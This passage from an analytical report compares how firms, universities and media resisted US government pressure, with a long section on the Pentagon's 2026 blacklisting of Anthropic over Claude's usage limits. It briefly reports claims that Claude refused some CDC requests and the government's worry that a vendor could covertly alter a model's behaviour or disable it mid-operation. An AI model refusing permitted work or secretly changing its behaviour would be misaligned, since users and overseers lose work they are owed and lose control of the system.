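The form of the demand also mattered. A court order is more coercive than a phone call, but it gave Apple a judge, a written legal theory to challenge and a public hearing where other companies could support it. Bondi's demand offered none of these. Apple could have refused, but it might then have faced a penalty with no stated connection to the app. In Britain, secrecy rules prevented Apple from explaining itself to customers and limited what it could tell even its own government. According to a letter from two members of the US Congress, which the tribunal quoted in November, Britain let Apple brief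 the attorney general and the vice president but not Congress.

Apple also depended more on the president in 2025 than in 2016. It makes most of its iPhones in China and India, and in May 2025 Trump threatened a tariff of at least 25% on iPhones made abroad. In August Cook promised another $100 billion of investment in the United States and gave Trump a glass plaque on a gold base. Trump said the same day that companies building in America would escape a planned tariff on computer chips. Two months later his attorney general called about ICEBlock. No public evidence shows that anyone mentioned tariffs, and Apple may have believed the warning about agents' safety. But keeping the app would have put a very valuable exemption at risk, and the app probably earned Apple nothing. Apple was also relying on the same administration for help against Britain.

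Apple's commercial interests fit this pattern. Apple sells phones partly on privacy, and in 2016 the Justice Department accused it of protecting its "public brand marketing strategy". If that was true, it helps to explain why Apple kept its commitment. Few people buy an iPhone because the App Store carries apps that officials dislike, so Apple had less commercial reason to resist removing them. We cannot separate these explanations using only three cases, because nearly all the explanations predict resistance in 2016 and compliance in the ICEBlock case.

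### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Employees were the main source of pressure on Google in 2018. Google had begun working in 2017 on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage. Military analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google said its software only marked images for humans to review and was for "non-offensive uses".

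Most employees learned of the contract early in 2018. About 4,000 signed a letter to Pichai that began by saying Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

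Pichai published a set of AI principles six days later. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for surveillance that violated international norms or for weapons, meaning technology whose main purpose was to injure people. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. The employees had won the end of one contract, but the promise was narrower than they had asked for. That October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

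Defence officials thought Google's position was wrong. Robert Work, who had set up Maven when he was deputy defense secretary, pointed out that Google was running an AI research centre in Beijing while refusing to help its own country's military. He also argued that better image analysis could save lives, including those of civilians.

### The dismissals of 2024

Google became less tolerant of internal protest soon after the Maven dispute. In November 2018 about 20,000 employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and managers did not punish them that day. But in August 2019 Google issued guidelines discouraging political debate at work, and that November it fired four employees who had been active in protests, saying they had broken data security rules.

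The next large confrontation was over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of the cloud division's chief executive. Police arrested nine. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all. It said each had taken part in the disruption, while organisers said some had only been standing nearby. Pichai wrote to staff that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

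The Maven and Nimbus protests are hard to compare because they used different methods. The Maven protesters mostly signed a letter and argued on internal forums, while the Nimbus protesters occupied an executive's office for hours, which many employers would fire people for. Even so, a Google employee deciding whether to protest after April 2024 knew that the company was willing to fire dozens of people at once.

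### Why Google removed the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of AI uses it had promised to avoid, including weapons and surveillance. In its new principles Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but rules out no category of use. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a widely used technology since 2018, that there was a global competition to lead in it, and that "democracies should lead". They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that supports national security.

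State pressure may have played a part, but the direct evidence is weak. Trump had been president for only two weeks, and no public record shows that his administration asked Google to change the principles. But Google had reasons to please him. A federal judge had ruled in 2024 that it held an illegal monopoly in search, and the Justice Department wanted to force it to sell its Chrome browser. YouTube, which Google owns, later paid $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over the suspension of his account. Dropping the pledge could therefore have been another case of silent compliance in advance.

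Competition explains the timing better. Google had begun moving back towards defence work years before Trump returned to office, and in December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud programme worth up to $9 billion. During 2024 several of its AI rivals loosened their restrictions or found defence partners. By 2025 the pledge was costing Google sales, and the Pentagon could buy similar models from Google's competitors.

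A real change of view is also plausible, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI persuaded many people in technology that defence work was legitimate. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders reportedly insisted that the military would never use its technology. His own account of why he changed his mind is weak evidence, though, because his company stands to gain from the change. Competition seems the strongest of the three explanations, but it is hard to separate from state pressure because Google's rivals were seeking government business while Google feared government regulation.

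### Military agreements and protests in 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a site for military staff, with Google's Gemini as the first model. In February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, hundreds of Google employees signed an open letter asking their company to also refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous killing without human oversight.

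On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject all classified military work. They argued that Google could not see what the military did with its models on secret networks, so refusing was the only way to be sure they were not misused. The next day The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had signed an agreement allowing classified use for "any lawful government purpose". The reported terms state that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the terms reportedly give Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions, so those limits are closer to a statement of intent than a restriction.

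Staff at Google DeepMind in London reportedly voted in May to seek union recognition, partly over military work. Internal objections may still have had some effect. Bloomberg reported that Google had withdrawn in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although Google told the government that it lacked the resources. If the review was the reason, Google still applied some limits case by case after deleting its public rule.

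### What had happened to the employees' bargaining power

| | Maven letter, 2018 | Classified work letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600 |
| Employees of Alphabet, Google's parent | About 85,000 | About 190,000 |
| Share who signed | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Value of the work | About $15 million at first | Up to $200 million under the 2025 contract |

Employee opinion changed less than the number of signatures did. The Maven letter circulated for weeks, while Google signed the 2026 agreement about a day after employees sent the second letter. Some employees who agreed with the second letter may also have been afraid to sign it.

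A rough calculation shows why the same protest would put less pressure on Google in 2026 than in 2018. Suppose that 5% of the people who sign a letter will quit if the company ignores it, and that replacing each one costs $500,000. Both figures are invented. In 2018 Google would have lost 200 people and $100 million, far more than the first Maven contract was worth. In 2026 it would have lost 30 people and $15 million, against a contract worth up to $200 million. The difference between the two years was less clear in practice, because internal emails from 2017 suggested that Maven might grow to $250 million a year.

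Employees had also lost bargaining power. In 2018 large technology companies were competing for engineers, and someone who left Google could expect to find another well-paid job quickly. In January 2023 Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs, about 6% of its workforce, and its rivals made large cuts too. Engineers who have watched colleagues lose their jobs are less likely to threaten to resign. Many software engineers had also become easier to replace. In October 2024 Pichai said that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, and the share has grown since.

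Leading AI researchers are an exception. In 2025 Meta offered some of them pay packages worth more than $100 million. If the 30 people leaving in the example were researchers who each cost $10 million to replace, Google would lose $300 million, more than the contract was worth. Their threat to leave is weaker because several of Google's main competitors had also signed military agreements. A researcher who objected to defence work could still punish Google by resigning, but would have to choose the next employer carefully to avoid the same work.

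## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's response

Before Google agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, the Pentagon demanded the same right from Anthropic, which refused. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. The administration responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor. Courts in San Francisco and Washington reached different conclusions about those measures.

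### The terms before the dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Department of War had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic restricts what people can do with its models in three ways:

- **Training.** It trains Claude to follow certain principles and to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons.
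- **Monitoring.** In the commercial version, software can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it. In Claude Gov it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.
- **Usage policy.** Customers promise in their contracts not to use Claude for certain purposes.

The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one. It allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy and could not see what military users typed, so it had to rely on the department to keep its promise.

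The department did not treat these terms as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year contract like Google's, worth up to $200 million.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

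Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets on its own, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Officials can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, for instance, so a promise to obey the law would not stop them from using AI to assemble those records into profiles of millions of people.

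On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and the government did not dispute it.

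Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He repeated an earlier offer to help the military move to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that agencies that depended on it, such as the Department of War, would have six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

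Agencies began to comply within hours. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security cut off access. On Monday 2 March, Michael completed a four-page memorandum justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's letter reached Anthropic the same day.

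### The government's case

The government mainly argues that officials answerable to voters should make military decisions, choosing among the uses of force and surveillance that Congress and the courts have made legal. It says a supplier that can forbid some of those uses gains what government lawyer Sharon Swingle called "an operational veto", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. Amodei partly agreed, writing that the department and not private companies makes military decisions, but he claimed the right to decide what Anthropic would sell.

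The second argument is about dependence. Commanders who plan an operation around an AI system need to know that it will work and that nobody will withdraw it halfway through. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He and the government's lawyers pointed to three events:

- In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency.
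- An Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation. Press reports linked this to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.
- At a meeting on 4 December 2025, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line.

The first event is weak evidence, because the health agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The second is also limited, because nobody has shown that the executive tried to stop anything, and Amodei told the department before the blacklisting that he had no objection to that use of Claude. The third would matter most if Michael described it accurately, since an officer who has to telephone a company during a crisis needs its approval. But he gave that description in a declaration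 written after Anthropic had sued.

Anthropic's executives testified that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before they install it. The government offered no evidence against this. Michael had sworn on 17 March that Anthropic could well shut off Claude during an operation, but he left the claim out of his next declaration, a week later.

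The government then focused on future models. According to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, government lawyers argued that large AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them as it would hardware. Anthropic could therefore train a new restriction into the next version and the military might not notice. Eric Hamilton, another government lawyer, said the worry was that Anthropic would "manipulate the software" instead of merely objecting, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

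This argument has some merit, because Anthropic does train its values into its models. But every AI company trains its models, and all of them are hard to inspect. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic in particular.

The government also argued that the department could end its own contracts for Claude and still depend on the model, because contractors build it into products they sell to the military. The San Francisco court answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict the use of barred subcontractors. The government's argument is still the best reason for a measure that covers contractors' military work, but it does not justify forbidding those contractors to use Claude for anything else. The government's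 lawyers did not try to defend that part of Hegseth's order.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth's designation relied on two statutes that required Anthropic to go to different courts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic, explains that only the D.C. Circuit can review action under the second statute. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in San Francisco and petitioned the D.C. Circuit.

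| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Defence act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
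| Court | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Result in 2026 | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

In San Francisco the case went to Rita Lin, the judge who had protected the University of California's grants. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. The injunction came 27 days after the blacklisting, compared with waits of four days or less for the law firms and 142 days for Harvard. Lin left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

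On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtained AI during a war, Bloomberg Government reported. The United States had begun fighting Iran at the end of February. The combined effect was that Anthropic could keep its contracts with civilian agencies but could not take on new defence contracts, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

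The same three judges heard the case on 19 May. Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, that it hardly mattered whether the company could tamper with the current model, because the military would need a very different one within three months. Dunbar replied that the department could decline to buy a model it distrusted, and that Congress had required officials to consider such milder steps first. Swingle said the department had chosen the designation because it had to act quickly. Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, saw no sign of malice by Anthropic and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

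### The San Francisco ruling of August

In a 59-page decision on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The company lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his powers as president. It also lost some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only temporary steps.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk increased as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had accepted the same two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security problem. Government lawyers argued that the department would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought officials had been quietly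 working towards a contract while publicly making an example of the company.

She also found that the department had broken the rules for using section 3252:

- The statute concerns covert acts by an adversary, but Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term.
- Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. His six identical letters discussed none.
- The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.
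- Anthropic received no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them before the government acted.

Lin also relied on what she saw as contradictions in the government's conduct. Three days before Hegseth declared Anthropic a danger, he had threatened to declare it essential to national defence. In April the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. It fits better with the government's argument about dependence, because officials can need a product and still dislike relying on a supplier that sets conditions. But as Lin read section 3252, it does not cover an open dispute about conditions.

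### The D.C. Circuit ruling and what has followed

A month later, the D.C. Circuit applied the other statute and reached the opposite result. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the department could reasonably doubt whether Claude would perform as needed. He noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into its models, that those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that the two sides had disagreed over Claude's use in a military operation.

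The two sides disagreed over what "manipulate" means. Anthropic argued that the neighbouring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", show that the word requires ill intent. The majority used a dictionary definition, to skilfully arrange, operate or control, so a company that openly restricts its product can be a supply-chain risk whatever its motives. In dissent, Henderson wrote that Congress had been concerned with deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she said the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

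The text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" in this law where the earlier one has "an adversary", which helps the government. But if "manipulate" requires no bad motive, it is unclear why Congress put "maliciously" just before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA warns that ordinary licence terms could now get a supplier excluded. That concern seems justified, since many software companies restrict how customers use their products. However, an agency head must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security.

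The judges in the two cases disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin concluded that officials would not have taken such measures without Anthropic's public criticism. The order of events partly supports both. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February as the penalty for refusing a term, two days before Amodei publicly refused. By then, Amodei had published a long essay on AI surveillance and weapons and discussed both subjects with The New York Times. The refusal of terms could explain an exclusion from military work, but not an order covering civilian agencies and contractors' private business, or the insults in both posts.

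They also disagreed about whether the procedure was fair. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. Under the 2018 law, an agency head may act first and give notice later when national security urgently requires it.

| Government measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Lin barred the agencies that acted on it from enforcing it |
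| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Struck down |
| Section 3252 designation | Struck down |
| Section 4713 exclusion from the department's supply chain | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The Pentagon never accepted that Lin's August ruling had ended the matter. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported in early September that Michael had posted that the label still applied. He was right, because Lin's ruling could not affect the section 4713 designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal her ruling. The ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit decided its case.

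On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and courts rarely grant such petitions. The court appears not to have ruled on the petition by early December, and the two sides have announced no settlement.

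### OpenAI's agreement and those of other rivals

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. The day before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the company shared Anthropic's two limits. When OpenAI published parts of the agreement, it listed three uses it would not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

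OpenAI's agreement let the department use the models for all lawful purposes. It barred them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control, whereas Anthropic's terms would have prohibited autonomous weapons even where the law allowed them. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood in 2026, so later changes could not loosen it. It also said it had better practical protection than a usage policy, because it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and assign employees with security clearances to the work. That is a reasonable point, given that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. But outsiders cannot judge how much protection OpenAI has, because it has not published the full contract.

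After criticism from users and staff, Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In early March, OpenAI and the department added a sentence stating that the system would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The Pentagon accepted some written language on surveillance from OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic, though it tied that language to existing law.

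| Company | Date (2026) | Reported terms | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | February | All lawful uses, on classified systems | None made public |
| OpenAI | 27 February, revised in March | All lawful purposes | Stated limits on surveillance and weapons, mostly tied to existing law |
| Google | April | Any lawful government purpose | A statement of what the models are not intended for, with no veto |
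| Anthropic | Refused | | Ban on two uses, even if lawful |

The rivals' willingness to sign made Hegseth's threat much more credible. He had told Amodei that other suppliers were available. If every leading AI company had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them or use weaker models. The companies faced a severe form of the collective-action problem, because a company that signed first avoided punishment and could also win the work Anthropic lost.

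Poor relations between the companies made a common position less likely. In a memo to staff on 27 February, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about them. The Information published the memo on 4 March, and Amodei apologised for its tone the next day. OpenAI still opposed punishing its rival, and Altman said publicly that the government should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

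### Support from employees and industry

Hundreds of Google employees and dozens of OpenAI employees signed the February open letter, but both companies signed Pentagon agreements anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the deal. Employees may have helped bring about the revision of OpenAI's contract, but many customers were also complaining at the time.

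Employees of rival firms also supported Anthropic in the San Francisco case, where 38 people from major AI companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief in their personal capacities. They argued that the government's measures would discourage AI experts from debating the technology's dangers. Lin cited their brief when she found that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking out. The government had not disputed that point, so the brief probably did not change the result.

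Industry groups had a more direct interest in the case. TechNet, CCIA and two other associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and their members feared that the government might treat them the same way. Microsoft, which sells to the military and offers Claude to its customers, also filed a brief in San Francisco.

In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen groups filed briefs for Anthropic and one person, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, filed for the government. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and civil liberties groups. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that OpenAI and Google employees filed in that case within four days of Anthropic's petition. Anthropic lost by two votes to one, but large firms were more willing to support it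 than they had been to support Perkins Coie. One likely reason is that an order against all of Anthropic's business with defence contractors also hurt the contractors, whereas a law firm's rivals stood to gain its clients.

### What made refusal possible

The Pentagon's own spending was a small part of Anthropic's income. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue the company reported in February 2026. Most of the rest came from businesses, which had no reason to leave over a dispute about autonomous weapons unless the government gave them one.

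An Anthropic executive estimated that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the government's other measures could together reduce the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the potential loss was at least twenty times the yearly value of the Pentagon contract. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but it is much less certain that it could have afforded to lose everyone who sold to the Pentagon. Lin's injunction kept that from being tested.

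Demand for Claude also gave Anthropic some bargaining power. Hegseth allowed six months to replace it, and the military reportedly used it in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's order. Interest in Mythos kept senior officials talking to Anthropic while their lawyers called the company untrustworthy. But this demand made the limits more objectionable to the Pentagon, because it would have had little reason to fight over a product it barely used.

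The existing contracts also helped Anthropic, because the department had already accepted their terms and the company could refuse by declining to change them. The terms were useful in court too, because Lin could point to two years of cooperation under them. A company that had first signed for all lawful uses and then asked for limits would have had a weaker case.

None of this explains why only Anthropic refused. Google's parent had about $400 billion in revenue in 2025 and could have given up a $200 million contract far more easily than Anthropic could. But Google had other reasons to avoid a fight, including its antitrust case. Anthropic had no comparable case pending, and the Pentagon could pressure it mainly through procurement.

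Leadership is the most plausible remaining difference. Amodei's account of his motives is not independent evidence, and a reputation for safety helps Anthropic attract customers and researchers. But the two restrictions were in the military's terms from the start, well before anyone could gain from a public dispute over them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, though no public evidence shows that its legal form decided the matter. Its leaders were willing to compromise with the military, since they had already given up most of the other restrictions when the Pentagon asked.

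### What refusal cost

Much of what the public knows about the harm comes from Anthropic, and some of it is forecast.

| Claim | Source | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 business customers asked about the measures in alarm | Anthropic executive | Trade groups described similar confusion among contractors |
| One partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration | Anthropic executive | The government did not dispute it |
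| Revenue from defence-related customers would fall by 50–100% | Anthropic executive's forecast | None, because the injunction blocked the measures |
| Total revenue in 2026 would fall by billions | Anthropic executive's forecast | None, for the same reason |
| Agencies stopped using Claude | Government records | Internal messages and public announcements |

The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown between April and June and that its valuation had risen. By August the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures in March, before they could do most of their damage. The growth shows that the label alone did not ruin the company, but not what a ban on dealing with any defence contractor would have done.

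Refusing also brought Anthropic some benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps on the weekend after the blacklisting, as some people left ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement. Downloads of a free app bring in little money at first, and Anthropic earned most of its income from businesses, so the new downloads probably offset only a small part of what it stood to lose.

Anthropic's clearest loss is its military work. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon projects. Those restrictions remain while the D.C. Circuit considers the rehearing petition, and the military has continued to buy from rivals that accepted its terms. Anthropic kept its promise by refusing, but the Pentagon can still seek AI for lawful surveillance or autonomous weapons from other suppliers.

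## Which features went with resistance across the cases

Anthropic refused a demand that richer AI companies accepted, and ABC News defied the Pentagon ten months after its owner paid to settle with Trump. The table compares the main cases on the features people most often use to explain such differences. The entries for exposure and legal claims are partly matters of judgment. A dash means no important action is publicly known.

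| Case | Outcome | Lever | Exposure | Who decided | Legal claim | Employees | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four law firms that sued | Held | Executive orders | Clients could leave within weeks | Partners | Strong; first block within 4 days of suing | Mostly stayed | Small firms signed briefs; most large ones stayed silent |
| Paul Weiss | Gave way | Executive order | Clients and deal lawyers could leave | Chairman and senior partners | Strong, unused | Many associates left later | Rivals courted its clients and lawyers |
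| Eight other law firms | Gave way | Threat of an order | Similar, but no order yet | Firm leaders | Strong if an order came | Some left later | Settled one after another |
| Columbia | Gave way | Grants | $400 million; modest reserves for its size | Trustees | Probably strong, unused | Sued alone and lost | Had not yet resisted |
| Harvard | Held | Grants, then others | $2.7 billion; very large endowment | President and governing board | Strong; ruling 135 days after suing | Sued first | Mostly helped later |
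| University of California | Leaders negotiated; a court blocked the demand | Grants and a proposed fine | $17 billion a year in federal money | Regents | Strong; injunction 59 days after staff sued | Sued and won | — |
| Northwestern | Gave way | Grants | $790 million | Interim president | Strong, unused | Voted 595 to 4 against giving in | Proposed a defence fund |
| Seven universities offered the compact | Held | Preference for future grants | Low at first | University leaders | Strong, not needed | Petitioned and marched | Refused within days of each other |
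| ABC, defamation suit | Gave way | Trump's lawsuit | Jury verdict; Disney's regulators | Disney | Uncertain | — | — |
| CBS, interview suit | Gave way | Trump's lawsuit; merger approval | $8 billion merger | Paramount | Strong | Two senior people resigned | — |
| ABC, Jimmy Kimmel | Gave way, then reversed | Licences | Stations and subscribers | Disney | Probably strong, unused | Unions and performers protested | Station owners dropped the show |
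| Associated Press | Held | Access | White House events | Its management | Disputed; injunction after 46 days, mostly suspended | — | Signed letters, kept their places |
| Pentagon reporters | Held | Access | Building passes | Newsrooms | Strong; ruling 106 days after the Times sued | Gave up passes | Refused together |
| Apple, iPhone (2016) | Held | Court order | Low | Executives | Serious, untested on appeal | — | Filed briefs |
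| Apple, Britain (2025) | Partly gave way | Secret notice | British customers | Executives | Undecided | — | — |
| Apple, ICEBlock (2025) | Gave way | Attorney general's demand | Tariff exemption | Executives | No order to appeal against | — | Google removed similar apps |
| Google, weapons pledge | Dropped it in 2025 | No known demand | Antitrust case; defence sales | Executives | Not relevant | Won it in 2018, could not save it | Already sought defence work |
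| Anthropic | Held | Contracts and a supply-chain label | Small contract, but billions in other sales | Company leaders | Split rulings; injunction 17 days after suing | — | Rivals signed; some of their staff filed briefs |

### Partners, parent companies and boards

Fear that partners would leave may explain why some law firms settled and others resisted, but it does not explain the cases in general. Law firm leaders had a great deal to lose personally, because a partner's pay falls when colleagues leave with their clients. University trustees lose no pay when a laboratory closes, so they should have found it easier to resist if personal loss explained who settled. Yet Columbia's trustees began conceding two weeks after the government cut the university's grants.

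The law firms that settled tended to be those that relied on deal work. An industry observer quoted in Above the Law's *When It Comes To Executive Orders, Did Practice ‘Pedigree’ Have An Impact* (2025) was not surprised that "firms that do deals for a living do a deal". Jenner & Block is the clearest exception, since it has a substantial deal practice but sued. Clients may also have mattered. Peter Zeughauser, a consultant to law firms, said in Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down* that the settling firms had given way to the government, their highest-earning partners and "the Trump supporters among their biggest clients".

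ABC is the best test of a parent company's influence, because Disney owned it throughout. Disney settled a lawsuit in 2024 and suspended Kimmel in September 2025, but a month later its news division refused to sign the Pentagon's form. Officials have more businesses to threaten when the owner is a conglomerate, and this seems to matter when they can connect the demand to one of those businesses. Kimmel's return doesn't fit this explanation well, because Disney still needed its broadcasting licences when it put him back on the air.

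Theories about university boards are harder to test. Lieberwitz (2026) argues that institutional changes since the 1980s have left university administrators less able and less willing to resist political attacks. That may help explain why so many universities settled, but it can't explain why Harvard didn't unless Harvard changed less than the others.

Washington Monthly's *How Universities Won Their Battle With Trump* (2026) offers a different theory, that resistance depends on whom leaders answer to. University presidents answer to students, professors and alumni who want them to resist, while company bosses answer to institutional shareholders who want them to give in. Northwestern doesn't fit this theory well, because its interim president signed a deal six weeks after a nearly unanimous faculty vote against giving in.

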